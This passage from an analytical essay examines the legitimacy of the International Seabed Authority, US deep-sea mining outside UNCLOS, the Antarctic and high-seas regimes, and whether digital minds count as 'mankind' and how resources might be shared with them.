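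Even if such a custom exists, the United States has a good claim to be a persistent objector. It set out its position in 1980, rejected Part XI in 1982 and has kept both the act and Lockheed's licences in force. Signing the 1994 Agreement and spending years as a provisional member of the Authority weakened that claim but did not clearly end it. The United States can therefore make a respectable case that it is not bound, but it has a much weaker case for expecting the parties to UNCLOS to recognise what its companies take, because those states are bound by Part XI, including its rule on recognition.

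### What the Authority and its members can do

The Authority has the most power over companies that hold its contracts. It may suspend or end a contract if the contractor commits serious, persistent and wilful breaches despite warnings, and it can fine a contractor for lesser breaches. Losing the contract held by its subsidiary NORI would hurt The Metals Company even if it had an American permit. The contract keeps companies from every UNCLOS party off NORI's site, which an American permit cannot do, so the group has a reason to hold both.

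But the Authority would have to show that NORI itself broke its contract, and a separate company made the American application. The inquiry that the Council requested in 2025, and that NORI challenged in court, could examine whether NORI helped its sister company, for instance by supplying data. The American application draws on more than a decade of environmental studies by the group and its partners, and NORI has been exploring under its contract since 2011.

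In July 2026 Belgium asked the Authority to investigate every legal means of enforcing its rules. Greenpeace and the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, wanted it to suspend or terminate contracts where necessary. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that members were also considering whether parts of the compliance rules needed to be clearer. The rules probably do need clarifying, since their drafters do not seem to have planned for a contractor whose sister company applies to a state outside the treaty.

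The other sanction applies to the metal. Article 137 of UNCLOS bars anyone from acquiring rights in minerals from the Area except through Part XI, and the parties must not recognise rights acquired in any other way. This would not affect nodules that went straight to an American refinery. The Metals Company wants to build one in Brownsville, Texas, but doubts that it will be ready for the first nodules, so it may send them to a plant in Hachinohe owned by the Japanese company PAMCO.

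Japan is a party to UNCLOS. If it applied Article 137 literally, its courts would have to find that the supplier had no right to sell the nodules. The convention does not specify how governments should enforce this, such as whether customs officers should turn the ship away or who could sue to recover the cargo. Japan would also have to weigh its duty against its alliance with the United States and its need for nickel and cobalt. American law is another obstacle, because NOAA may allow processing abroad only if the mine would not be viable without it, and it can require the company to return the metal to the United States.

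Refusing recognition would work best early in the supply chain. Once a refinery has turned nodules into nickel and mixed it with nickel from Indonesia, a buyer in Germany can trace its origin only through paperwork. States can act more easily against the mining ship and the parent company. The ship, *Hidden Gem*, belongs to Allseas, a contractor based in Switzerland. The 1980 act requires any vessel used for mining to be registered in the United States, but re-registering the ship would not change where Allseas is based. Switzerland and Canada are parties to UNCLOS, which makes states responsible for ensuring that their nationals, and companies their nationals effectively control, comply with Part XI. Either government could order a company under its jurisdiction to stop, and banks and insurers might withdraw if they expected such an order.

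The parties to UNCLOS cannot take the United States to the Tribunal in Hamburg without US consent. In July 2026 they discussed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber for advisory opinions on the legal implications of activities outside UNCLOS. An advisory opinion could clarify the duties of Japan, Switzerland and Canada, and would give lenders a clearer view of the risk, but it would not bind the United States.

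States could also retaliate over other parts of the law of the sea. In December 2023 the United States claimed about a million square kilometres of continental shelf beyond 200 miles from its coasts, relying on rules in UNCLOS that it regards as customary law. Russia and China have objected that a country outside the convention cannot pick the parts it likes. If more governments took that view, American companies would have less secure rights to the oil and minerals in that area. But most coastal states also benefit when the United States treats those rules as binding, so they have reason to be careful about making this threat.

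## Whether these bodies have earned the right to decide for mankind

The Authority's members claim that it alone may regulate mining in the Area, even when the miner comes from a country outside UNCLOS. Unless customary law settles the matter, outsiders have reason to respect that claim only if the Authority has a right to make the rules. Wolfrum's *Legitimacy of International Law and the Exercise of Administrative Functions* treats the Authority as one of the few international bodies that legislate and administer much as a state does.

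Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) proposes five criteria for judging such bodies: the continuing consent of democratic states, minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit, integrity, and openness to challenge. A body's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these it meets and the more fully it meets them. The paper argues that the consent of states is not enough, because a government that tyrannises its people has no authority to pass on, and that requiring world democracy is not sensible, because no world electorate exists. It also holds that a body can be legitimate without being just, in which case people should try to reform it rather than obstruct it.

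### The Authority against the standard

The Authority does well on consent. Nearly every democracy belongs, including Germany, Japan, India and Brazil, and Buchanan and Keohane do not require all of them to agree. The United States' absence matters more than most, because its companies are among the few preparing to mine. Many members also take little part. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 49 were at least two years behind with their dues in July 2026, and six of those had never paid anything. Representatives of 85 members attended the Assembly that month. If that count is complete, attendance fell just short of the majority of members that UNCLOS requires for a quorum.

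To be minimally morally acceptable, a body must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. The Authority meets this standard, though mainly because it has not approved a mine. Sediment plumes from mining might reach fisheries that islanders depend on for food. Morgera and Lily (2022), in *Public participation at the International Seabed Authority*, link the Authority's decisions to the human rights that depend on marine biodiversity. Morgera (2024), in *Participation of Indigenous peoples in decision making over deep seabed mining*, says the Legal and Technical Commission has allowed tests of harmful technology without enough public participation. That is a serious complaint about procedure, but not yet a violation of basic rights. The standard ignores the loss of a seabed species unless people suffer from it, which some readers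 will consider a fault.

Comparative benefit is harder to judge. The Authority has produced neither minerals nor money for mankind. Jaeckel, Ardron and Gjerde concluded in *Sharing benefits of the common heritage of mankind* (2016) that the regime was not ready to share benefits effectively. The sharing rules are still unfinished.

But the Authority should be judged against feasible alternatives. Under national licensing, two governments could license the same field to rival companies. The Authority has prevented this among its members for thirty years. Poor countries could also lose the sites reserved for them. Applications made outside UNCLOS already overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved areas, nearly the size of Austria. The Authority is better than national licensing, though far less useful than its founders promised. A reformed Authority would be better still, and Buchanan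 and Keohane think it counts against those in charge of a body if they could make it much more effective but persistently fail to do so.

Integrity requires a body to follow its own rules and pursue its stated goals. The clearest lapse is that the review of the whole regime is overdue. In July 2026 the Finance Committee's chair, Kenneth Wong, reported that the secretariat might have exceeded a 15 per cent limit on moving money between parts of the budget. He also reported that the fund helping members from developing countries attend the two expert committees was repeatedly overdrawn. Conflicts of interest are an older worry. Morgera points out that no legal rule requires the Commission's members to act independently, and U4's *Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority* examines the resulting risks, including corruption.

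This is much less serious than the UN's Oil-for-Food scandal, which Buchanan and Keohane use as an example of lost integrity. More than half of the companies in that programme paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle. The Authority only just passes on integrity, and it helps that its own committee disclosed the budget problems and that members are drafting a whistle-blowing policy.

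It does worst on openness to challenge. Outsiders need information to judge everything else about a body, so Buchanan and Keohane compare one that withholds it to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. They also want outsiders to be able to contest a body's goals as well as its performance. Environmental groups can speak at Council meetings, and in July 2026 Greenpeace questioned whether NORI had kept to its contract in good faith. The Council extended the contract in a decision identical to those for a German and a Chinese contractor, so it did not address the objection there. The Council negotiated its response to the Commission's reports in private.

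Campaigners have had more success on the larger question of whether to mine at all, and dozens of governments now agree with them. The former Secretary-General, Michael Lodge, called debating that question "useless and counterproductive" in a 2018 article. The periodic review of whether the regime works is the natural occasion for that debate, but several members want to finish the mining regulations first.

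These results give the Authority a reasonable claim to keep order among explorers, and give other states, including the United States, a moral reason not to undermine it. Its claim to approve the permanent, large-scale removal of minerals is much weaker. To earn that right, it would need to complete the review, agree how to share the proceeds, and give reasons that outsiders can test. Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, criticises the standard itself. The standard leaves room for judgement because it does not say how much each part should count, and someone who cared mostly about consent would judge the Authority more favourably.

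### The argument that the Authority speaks for mankind

UNCLOS makes a stronger claim than a right to regulate, because it has the Authority act on behalf of mankind as a whole. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Nearly every state belongs to the Authority.
2. Each state represents its people.
3. The Council represents the states fairly.
4. The Authority's decisions serve the people they are supposed to benefit.

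The first premise is close to true. About seven-eighths of humanity lives in countries that are party to UNCLOS. Roughly a billion people live in countries that are not, including the United States, Ethiopia, Iran and Turkey.

The second is false as it stands. Many members are not democracies, and even democratic governments rarely ask voters about the seabed. A government may also speak mainly for a company. Roland Holst, in *Exploiting the deep seabed for the benefit of humankind*, describes how the two-year rule let one sponsoring state pressure the whole organisation while relaying a private contractor's priorities. Defenders can rely on the democratic members alone, but then the argument no longer covers people under other governments.

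Whether the third premise is true depends on what "fairly" means. Nauru's 12,000 people have the same vote in the Assembly as India's 1.4 billion, so one Nauruan counts for as much as about 120,000 Indians. The Council's voting rules protect a few investing states far better than they protect developing ones. One could defend these rules as a concession needed to keep the investors in, but they represent neither people nor states equally.

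The fourth premise is the weakest. No record of benefits supports it, and members keep postponing the review that might provide one. Roland Holst argues that the word "humankind" hides a conflict between those who want the metal, those who want the money and those who want the seabed left alone. In her view, no single idea of the public interest may take precedence, so mining cannot be necessary to benefit humankind. This probably goes too far, because a public body can legitimately weigh one interest against another. But it has to show how it weighed them, and the Authority often does not. For example, Jaeckel and colleagues note that there was little discussion of the consequences of letting some applicants offer the Enterprise a stake instead of a reserved site, although a stake gives no developing country a place to gain mining experience.

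The conclusion also depends most on this premise. A trustee can act for children who never chose it if it serves them well, so a good record would make up for much of what is wrong with the second and third premises. This is also the only premise that covers later generations, who have no governments to represent them. Recruiting more members or changing the voting rules would not make this premise true.

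### Antarctica: the convention that gave way to a ban

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Seven of them claim parts of the continent, and the treaty suspends the dispute over these claims. The treaty now has 58 parties, but only 29 can vote. These are the original twelve and the later members that have done substantial research in Antarctica.

The treaty contained no rules on minerals. In the 1970s, as oil prices rose, the voting states began to fear a dispute over them, and in June 1988 they adopted a mining convention in Wellington. Companies could have prospected without a permit as long as their sponsoring state gave notice. Before anyone could explore further, a new commission would have had to open the area by consensus, which would have given every member a veto. A committee of ten states would then have decided on permits. It would have included any state that claimed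 the land, the United States and the Soviet Union.

Countries outside this group had no right to a share of the proceeds. Malaysia had complained since 1982 that a small club was running a continent that should belong to everyone, and in 1983 it helped put Antarctica on the UN General Assembly's agenda.

Nineteen states signed the convention and none ratified it. In January 1989 an Argentine supply ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula and spilled about 600,000 litres of fuel. Two months later the *Exxon Valdez* spilled far more oil in Alaska. Australia announced in May that it would not sign, and France soon joined it in proposing a ban. Australia had environmental motives, but some of its ministers also objected to giving up royalties from land that it claims. The convention could not work without the consent of the claimant states, so these two refusals stopped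 it.

In October 1991 the voting states signed the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research and has been in force since 1998. From 2048 any voting state can call a conference to review the ban, and people often mistake that year for the ban's expiry date. To lift the ban after such a conference, three-quarters of the voting states would have to ratify the change, including all 26 that had a vote in 1991, and binding rules on mining would have to be in force. A state that proposed a change could leave the protocol if the change had not taken effect within three years.

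The Antarctic system does worse than the Authority on consent, because 29 governments decide for everyone. But its members were more willing to reconsider, and gave up a convention they had spent six years negotiating. Malaysia itself joined the treaty in 2011. The members gave up very little by banning mining, though, because nobody had found a deposit worth mining under the ice, so the ban is weak evidence that states would give up a profitable mine. A ban also avoids the hardest part of common heritage, because there is nothing to divide.

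### The high seas agreement: sharing before there is a profit

UNCLOS left seabed animals and their genes out of the common heritage. In June 2023, after nearly two decades of talks, governments adopted an agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction that covers both. It entered into force on 17 January 2026, and by 24 March it had 86 parties, including China, Germany, Japan, France and Brazil, according to National Law Review's *High Seas Treaty Takes Force* (2026). It also provides for protected areas, environmental impact assessments, and help for developing countries with technology and training.

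Developing countries wanted marine genetic resources to be common heritage, while many industrial states wanted the freedom of the high seas to apply. The text lists both principles without choosing between them, and sets out what a country must do when it collects and uses these resources.

Suppose a Japanese research ship plans to collect a sponge from the deep Pacific. Japan must notify a public clearing house, normally six months before the voyage. The sample then gets an identifier, and researchers elsewhere can access it and its genetic sequence through public collections and databases. If a company later uses the sequence in a medicine, Japan must report that too. An interim secretariat already exists, and the United Nations' *BBNJ Agreement* website has a section for notifications about genetic resources.

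Rich parties must also pay before anyone has sold a medicine. Each owes a special fund half the amount of its dues to the agreement's budget, so a country with dues of $400,000 pays another $200,000. The parties can later replace this with other payments, such as a percentage of sales or a fee based on how much a country uses the resources. If they cannot reach consensus, they can make the change by a three-quarters vote, though a party may delay the new terms for itself by up to four years.

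The amounts will probably be small at first. If the annual budget were $10 million and rich parties paid three-quarters of it, the fund would receive $3.75 million. But poor countries would not have to wait for a successful product, as they have had to wait for a seabed mine. Sharing is also easier, because many laboratories can use the same genetic sequence at once, while only one refinery can process a given nodule.

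It is too early to know whether any of this works. The first conference of the parties is due in January 2027, according to the High Seas Alliance's *CBD COP-17 Briefings* (2026), and must settle the budget and committees. The United States has signed but not ratified the agreement, so it may attend but not vote. The Authority still controls mining, but The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?* explains that parties must promote the agreement's conservation goals in other bodies, including the Authority. This gives campaigners in Kingston a new argument against governments that belong to both.

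### What so few cases can prove

The table compares these two cases with the space and seabed regimes. It lists the two versions of Part XI in separate rows because the change between them is the closest thing to an experiment in this comparison.

| Regime | Membership | Do the capable states take part? | Redistribution | Working institution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nearly 120 | Yes | General duty to benefit all countries; no payments | None | No territorial claims on the Moon; ownership of extracted material disputed |
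| Satellite positions under the ITU | Nearly all states | Yes | Reserved positions, no money | Yes | Orderly use; many reserved positions empty |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | 17 | No leading space power | Promised, without terms | None | No rules on mining |
| Part XI as adopted in 1982 | 60 ratifications by late 1993 | Almost none | Detailed duties to pay and to share technology | Preparatory Commission only | Rewritten before anyone applied it |
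| Part XI as revised in 1994 | 172 | All but the United States | Equitable share, still without terms | Yes | 31 exploration contracts, no mine, no payments |
| Antarctic minerals convention, 1988 | 19 signatures, no ratifications | Many signed | None for outsiders | None | Abandoned |
| Madrid Protocol, 1991 | Just over 40 | Yes | Nothing to share | Yes | No mining |
| High seas agreement, 2023 | 86 by March 2026 | Many, but not the United States | Data, samples and payments from rich parties | Being set up | Too early to judge |

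The table has counterexamples to several general claims. China, Japan, Germany and France have joined two agreements that contain a duty to share, so such a duty does not always keep capable states out. The phrase "common heritage" does not by itself keep them out either. The Authority's record shows that near-universal membership does not guarantee results. In Antarctica, a body has produced results while excluding most of the world from its votes.

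The cases are much less useful for showing what causes success. They are not independent, because many of the same governments negotiated them and lawyers carried arguments from one to the next. The revision of Part XI is the best evidence that terms matter, since industrial states joined after the obligations changed, while the seabed and the principle stayed the same. But the Cold War had also just ended, and the old terms were about to enter into force. The comparison supports the claim that the original terms kept some states out, but it cannot show how much each change contributed, or that a fairer Authority would have produced a mine.

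Another explanation for the lack of mines is that mining the seabed or the Moon was unprofitable. The best test is whether mines have opened where common heritage does not apply. Saudi Arabia and Sudan agreed in 1974 to develop the metal-rich mud of the Atlantis II Deep, a basin in the Red Sea between them, and a German company tested equipment there in 1979. They needed no permission from the Authority and owed it nothing, yet there is still no commercial mine. In 2016 Jaeckel and colleagues thought that mining could conceivably begin soon in a country's own waters. The most advanced such project was Solwara 1, off Papua New Guinea, where Nautilus had held a mining lease since 2011. The company became insolvent in 2019 without opening the mine. American companies have had a national law in their favour since 2015, but none has a mine on the Moon.

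This evidence makes cost a better explanation than common heritage for the lack of mines before the 2020s. Uncertainty about the common heritage rules can also raise costs, because a bank will charge more to finance a mine when nobody knows the royalty or whether a buyer may accept the metal. Contractors blame the missing regulations for their slower exploration, but they would have reason to do so even if the real problem were the price of nickel.

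But the cost of mining does not excuse everything the members left undone. They could have finished the sharing rules, held the reviews and opened more of the committees' work before mining was profitable. Agreeing on shares may even have been easier while no money was at stake. The American permit process may soon provide a better test of the economic explanation. If The Metals Company gets a permit and still cannot finance a mine, cost will look like the main obstacle. If it mines at a profit while companies under the Authority are still waiting for regulations, the Authority's delay will look much more important.

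## Whether digital minds fall within mankind, and what they could claim

The argument about who may decide for mankind assumes we already know who belongs to it. UNCLOS and the space treaties use "mankind" without defining it, but digital minds would make a definition necessary.

A brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to remember, want and decide as that person would. Nobody can yet build one of a human. An AI that isn't copied from anyone's brain is harder to include in mankind, because it has no human ancestor.

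### Four readings of "mankind"

Treaty provisions on benefits often treat mankind as a collection of states. The Moon Agreement, for example, provides for an equitable sharing of benefits "by all States Parties". On this reading, neither a digital mind nor a fisherman in Peru has a claim of their own, and both would depend on a government to pass on a share.

This reading is too narrow. The article *Legal status of humankind in International law* points out that stateless people belong to humankind too, and that a government might not share fairly with its own citizens. Even the International Seabed Authority does not fully follow this reading. Its consultants considered treating the state, rather than the individual person, as the unit of mankind, but did not adopt the idea. Their formulas count people when calculating payments to governments.

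Gál (2004) found in *Some Remarks to General Clauses of Treaty Space Law* that dictionaries and lawyers generally take mankind to mean all human beings, whatever their nationality. If that means people now alive, an emulation's case depends on whether it is the person whose brain it copies. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think a person can survive as an emulation, much as someone survives a coma. If a woman dies and a single emulation carries on her life, she arguably keeps her place in mankind. The case is harder if she is still alive, or if someone runs a thousand copies of her, because either mankind gains a thousand members or the copies share one place. An AI with no human ancestor is not a human being, so it has no place in mankind on this reading.

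A third reading adds people who have died or are not yet born. Mani (1996) describes common heritage as something to preserve for future generations, and the Moon Agreement requires "due regard" for their interests. A UNESCO declaration quoted in Southern Fried Science's *What I'm watching for at this month's ISA meeting* lets present generations use the common heritage if they do not compromise it irreversibly. *Legal status of humankind* includes everyone who was, is or will be born of another human being. That would cover a child born on Mars, and the article would also include human clones. An emulation is not born, although it continues a person who was. Calling AIs humanity's descendants because people made them would stretch a word meant to protect later generations of people.

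The last reading of "mankind" is biological. An emulation has no body or genes, so a strict test of species membership excludes it along with every other digital mind.

| Reading of "mankind" | Emulation of a human | AI with no human ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| States | Only through a state that counts it | Only through a state that counts it |
| People now alive | Yes, if it continues a person's life | No |
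| Past, present and future generations | Arguable, because the original person was born | No, unless "descendants" includes whatever people make |
| The human species | No, on a biological test | No |

Lawyers interpret a treaty by the ordinary meaning of its words, in context and in light of its purpose. Under the ordinary meaning of "mankind", an emulation of a human brain has an arguable case for inclusion, and an AI has almost none. These treaties were meant to stop whoever had the best technology from taking everything before others could arrive. It is less clear how that purpose applies to digital minds, since they might be latecomers who need the protection or might have the best technology themselves. Including AIs would probably require an amendment or a new treaty.

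Membership of mankind would also bring a digital mind only limited legal benefits. Most lawyers reject the view of Aldo Armando Cocca, who drafted Argentina's Moon proposal, that the Outer Space Treaty made mankind itself a legal person. Their reason is that no organisation represents mankind independently of states. Gál adds that a legal person must have duties as well as rights, and that mankind never authorised anyone to speak for it. A human being therefore cannot go to court and demand a share of the seabed, and neither could a digital mind that counted as part of mankind. Its membership would still change whose interests the Authority had to weigh and how it divided the money.

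### Equipment for which a state answers

Present law treats an AI as property. The Moon Agreement distinguishes a state's personnel from its vehicles and equipment. Any person on the Moon counts as an astronaut, and states must offer shelter to persons in distress. Equipment remains its owner's property, and in an emergency that threatens human life, a state may use another state's equipment and supplies. A stranded crew could therefore take the power supply from a computer running a digital mind to keep their heaters on, and would only have to report it.

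A state is responsible for what the equipment does. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps control over it, and the launching state is liable for damage it causes to others. On the seabed, Article 139 of UNCLOS makes states responsible for their nationals and for companies under their control (United Nations, *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*).

Article 137 bars any "natural or juridical person" from appropriating the seabed. A company is a juridical person, so the law already gives legal personality to things that are not human. A parliament could do the same for an AI, which might then apply for a mining contract if a state sponsored it. But a right to hold a contract is different from a right to benefit as part of mankind. The company NORI holds a contract without being part of mankind, and an AI could be in the same position.

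An AI that nobody owned would fall into a gap in the seabed rules, because it would be neither a person whom Article 137 addresses nor such a person's tool. Those rules assume that someone owns the machine. In space, the launching state would still be liable for the hardware.

### Whether they would matter morally

Being property in law does not settle whether something matters for its own sake. Dogs are property too, and most people think cruelty to a dog wrongs the dog.

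Researchers disagree about whether digital minds could matter in this way. Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 67 experts in 2025, and most thought it at least 50 per cent likely that computers with subjective experience would exist by 2050. Some of the experts work on digital minds, so the sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. The same year, the AI company Anthropic assessed the welfare of its model Claude Opus 4 and found consistent preferences and apparent distress at harmful requests. This is weak evidence of feeling, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of expressions of preference and distress. Anthropic itself left the moral significance of the findings open.

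The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism and not on computation alone. Dorsch and colleagues wrote the same year that care should go to beings that must constantly rebuild their own unstable parts from their surroundings, as living bodies do. On either view, even a perfect emulation might have no welfare to protect. The philosopher Jonathan Birch takes seriously both the risk that people will wrongly believe a chatbot is conscious and the risk that they will fail to recognise a consciousness very unlike their own.

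Nobody can settle now whether some digital minds matter about as much as people do. The distribution problem arises only if they do, but a body that waited for certainty might have allocated the resources before it had an answer.

### How digital minds could out-claim humans

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose, so a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build such beings. They call them "super-beneficiaries", meaning beings that gain far more well-being from a unit of resources than a human does.

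One route is a low need for resources, since a digital mind requires no food or housing. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life. Another route is speed. If those minds also thought a thousand times faster than a human, they would experience 120,000 times as much subjective time.

Engineers could also change what minds enjoy. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure because an animal can lose its whole future in a fire, while no single meal is worth as much. A designed mind need not have that imbalance, or grow bored. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a mind could be happy wanting only something easily satisfied, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist. Some of these routes to well-being work only on particular theories of what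 it is, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that with so many routes, at least one is likely to work.

The argument also depends on how many digital minds there are. A company can copy software as fast as it can buy hardware, so digital minds could come to outnumber humans well within a human lifetime. Even people who reject utilitarianism would then face a problem if they believe in equal treatment. A basic income that paid every mind the same amount would soon run out of money or fall below what a human needs to live on, and digital minds would outvote humans under one person, one vote.

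*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an essay written for Arb Research, objects to treating the number of digital minds as evidence that they are super-beneficiaries, meaning individuals that use resources unusually well. Large numbers do not show that any one digital mind does so, or that together they get more from each unit of resources than humans would.

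The objection is right, and it matters because different rules expose humans to different dangers. Suppose there are ten digital minds for every human, and each needs as much as a human and enjoys it no more. None is a super-beneficiary, yet equal shares would leave humans with a tenth of what the digital minds receive. Suppose instead there is only one digital mind, which gains a million times as much from each resource as a human does. It would take a single share under equal division, too little for humans to notice, but could take everything under a rule that maximises well-being. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish mass-produced minds from exceptional individuals in their abstract, so the flaw is mostly in how they define and organise their cases.

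Their factual claims are less secure. The essay notes that they give little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive than people. It also questions whether a mind that never tired of a pleasure could function, because it might get stuck repeating the same experience.

### What equal shares would leave for humans

These figures are illustrations and do not come from Shulman and Bostrom. If 8 billion humans and 8 billion digital minds each received an equal share, humans would get half of everything. With 80 billion digital minds, humans would get 9 per cent; with 800 billion, 1 per cent; and with 80 trillion, 0.01 per cent. A company that started with a million digital minds and doubled the number every month would reach 80 trillion in a little over two years, if it had enough hardware.

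Equal shares could leave humans with too little energy to live, even if the Sun's whole output were divided. If each digital mind used 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, the Sun could power roughly 2 × 10²⁵ of them. With that many minds, an equal share would be about 20 watts, while a human body needs about 100 watts in food.

The formulas for dividing seabed revenue have a different weakness, which is that the result depends on whom a census counts. They use a country's share of total population, as the International Seabed Authority (2022) defines it, and its income per head. In the earlier example, Alta (100 million poor people), Brisa (1 million equally poor people) and Corda (20 million rich people) shared $100 million. Suppose Corda now hosts a billion digital minds and counts them as residents.

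| Rule | Corda's share without digital minds | If they earn as much per head as Corda's humans | If they add nothing to national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population only | $16.5m | $91.0m | $91.0m |
| Original formula (η = 1) | $1.0m | $33.6m | $96.3m |
| Geometric mean | $8.3m | $39.4m | $82.3m |

Under the original formula, minds that earn nothing increase Corda's weight in two ways, by raising its population and by lowering its income per head. A rich country with a large data centre therefore counts as populous and poor. Corda has 51 times as many residents as before, so its weight rises by a factor of 51 squared, or about 2,600. Alta's payment falls from $98 million to $3.7 million.

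The cap of 16.31 per cent in the Authority's model would limit this, but a company could get around it by spreading its computers across several countries. The money would go to governments, which would have a reason to host digital minds but no duty to spend any of it on them. If states ever count digital minds in a formula, they will first have to decide how to treat copies.

### The case for 0.01 per cent

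Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. They favour the third. A utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible would consider it about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. An ordinary human might consider it at least 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make total resources so large.

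They think both sides should prefer the compromise in advance to an all-or-nothing gamble, because each has to give up so little. It also protects against being wrong about ethics, and it gives two parties that might otherwise fight a reason not to.

Even a very small share of the Sun's output is a large amount of power. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. One ten-thousandth of the Sun's output is therefore around 220,000 times what the Earth receives. Divided among 8 billion people, that share would give each person nearly 5 trillion watts, or about a quarter of the power the whole world now uses.

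The Arb Research essay objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain the figure of 90 per cent. They presumably assume that extra resources matter less to people who already have a lot. Suppose a person's well-being rises by one unit each time their power supply grows tenfold, starting from zero at 100 watts. If humans had the whole Sun, each would have 14.7 units, and with 0.01 per cent of it each would have 10.7, or 73 per cent as much. For a galaxy of 100 billion such stars, 0.01 per cent would give each person 84 per cent as much as the whole. On this assumption 90 per cent is optimistic but not absurd, and it could be too low if people's needs level off sooner. The essay also notes that Bostrom once suggested that advanced technology might give people new ways to live better that take a lot of resources, which would lower the figure.

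The compromise works only when there is an enormous amount to divide. In the Authority's model of $250 million a year, the whole of humanity would receive 0.01 per cent, or $25,000, which is less than Fiji alone would receive. This makes the split unsuitable for the resources that space and seabed bodies are likely to allocate soon.

The 0.01 per cent that humans get under the compromise is not a principled minimum either. Bostrom and Shulman later suggested three minimums, each with a weaker case behind it than the one before: that everyone should have access to a fantastically good life, that everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, and that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of those resources, for example 10 per cent. For 8 billion people, the second adds up to only 0.0008 per cent, while 10 per cent is a thousand times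 the human share under the compromise. Bostrom and Shulman also think past generations may count as equal beneficiaries, so living people might have to share even the human portion with them.

Group prioritarianism is one way to derive a human share. On this view, extra well-being counts for less when it goes to a group that already has a lot. Suppose that the value of a group's well-being rises with its square root, and that digital minds turn resources into well-being k times as efficiently as humans. The best human share is then 1/(k + 1), or 0.01 per cent when k is 9,999. If value rises with the logarithm instead, humans should get half. The human share depends mostly on the choice of curve, and there is no obvious way to choose. The view also requires a reason to treat humans and digital minds as two groups rather than one or several thousand.

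### Whether humans may come first

Humans could argue that they were here first, but this fits poorly with common heritage in space, which exists to deny first comers a title to what they reach. Gál also asks from whom mankind could have inherited the Moon, since nobody owned it before. The argument from being first is stronger for things that people already depend on, such as land, water and the sunlight that reaches the Earth, because taking those away would ruin existing lives, while sharing an asteroid would only disappoint people who had hoped to have all of it.

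A related argument is that humans owe nothing to minds that do not yet exist, and may avoid the problem by never creating them. For a similar reason, the philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes creating beings with stronger claims than ours. Shulman and Bostrom reply that if only existing people matter, nobody has a reason to limit climate change for the sake of those born later. The Arb Research essay answers that one can reject that extreme view and still deny that creating happy beings is good in itself. That answer is a fair defence of not creating super-beneficiaries, but it gives no reason to neglect them once they exist. It would also be strange to argue that future minds do not count under a regime meant to protect the unborn.

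The more familiar argument is that special ties justify favouring humans, just as parents may favour their own children and governments spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression. Someone may also have closer ties to an AI colleague than to a human stranger on another continent, so special ties would not always justify favouring humans. The argument is especially weak for common heritage, because governments agreed to share it on a "non-discriminatory basis".

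The argument from bargaining power is the least attractive, but it may be the most important in practice. On some theories, fair terms are those that self-interested parties would accept, so humans could demand a large share while they are stronger. Shulman and Bostrom think this comes close to "might makes right". It would also let digital minds demand a large share if they became stronger than humans.

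The main principle against human priority is substrate non-discrimination, which holds that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or silicon. A companion principle extends this to beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Together they would keep a conscious emulation from being denied moral status for having no body or never having been born. They do not protect a digital mind without conscious experience. The Arb Research essay calls the name "substrate non-discrimination" misleading, because someone who thinks only neurons can be conscious can accept the principle and still deny computers any moral status.

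Equal status does not require identical treatment. The essay compares humans to disabled people, who receive extra benefits because they need more to live equally well. On that basis, a state could pay humans more than digital minds without discriminating. This is a good argument for guaranteeing humans enough to live on, but not for giving them most of the Solar System. It would be weaker if resources were so scarce that keeping one human alive meant shutting down a hundred digital minds.

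Shulman and Bostrom tentatively defend designing digital minds that want humans to keep their privileges, because programmers have to give a new mind some preferences and there may be no neutral default. But they also warn that engineered consent is not a reliable safeguard. If digital minds accept a 0.01 per cent share because their makers built them to, their agreement is poor evidence that the share is fair.

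Limits on copying would be easier to defend, because they could apply to everyone. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people who could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Governments would soon demand that parents show they could support their children, or would ration permits. They might also require anyone who copied themselves to share one vote with their copies. If those rules would be fair to humans, they would be fair to digital minds with the same abilities. They would stop Corda from multiplying its share by filling a data centre with copies of itself, but they would not affect a single mind that gains a million times as much from each watt as a human does.

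## What the record implies for terms between humans and digital minds

Somebody would have to set and enforce limits on copying, and somebody would have to decide what share of space each group gets. The history of the space and seabed regimes suggests a pessimistic argument about who that could be:

1. The bodies that claimed to allocate resources for all humans lacked the consent of the states most able to take those resources.
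2. They delivered little of what they promised.
3. Dividing space between humans and digital minds is a harder task of the same kind.
4. So no existing body could legitimately set the terms.

The drafters of those regimes were not thinking about digital minds, so applying their experience to digital minds is an inference at every step.

### Testing the argument

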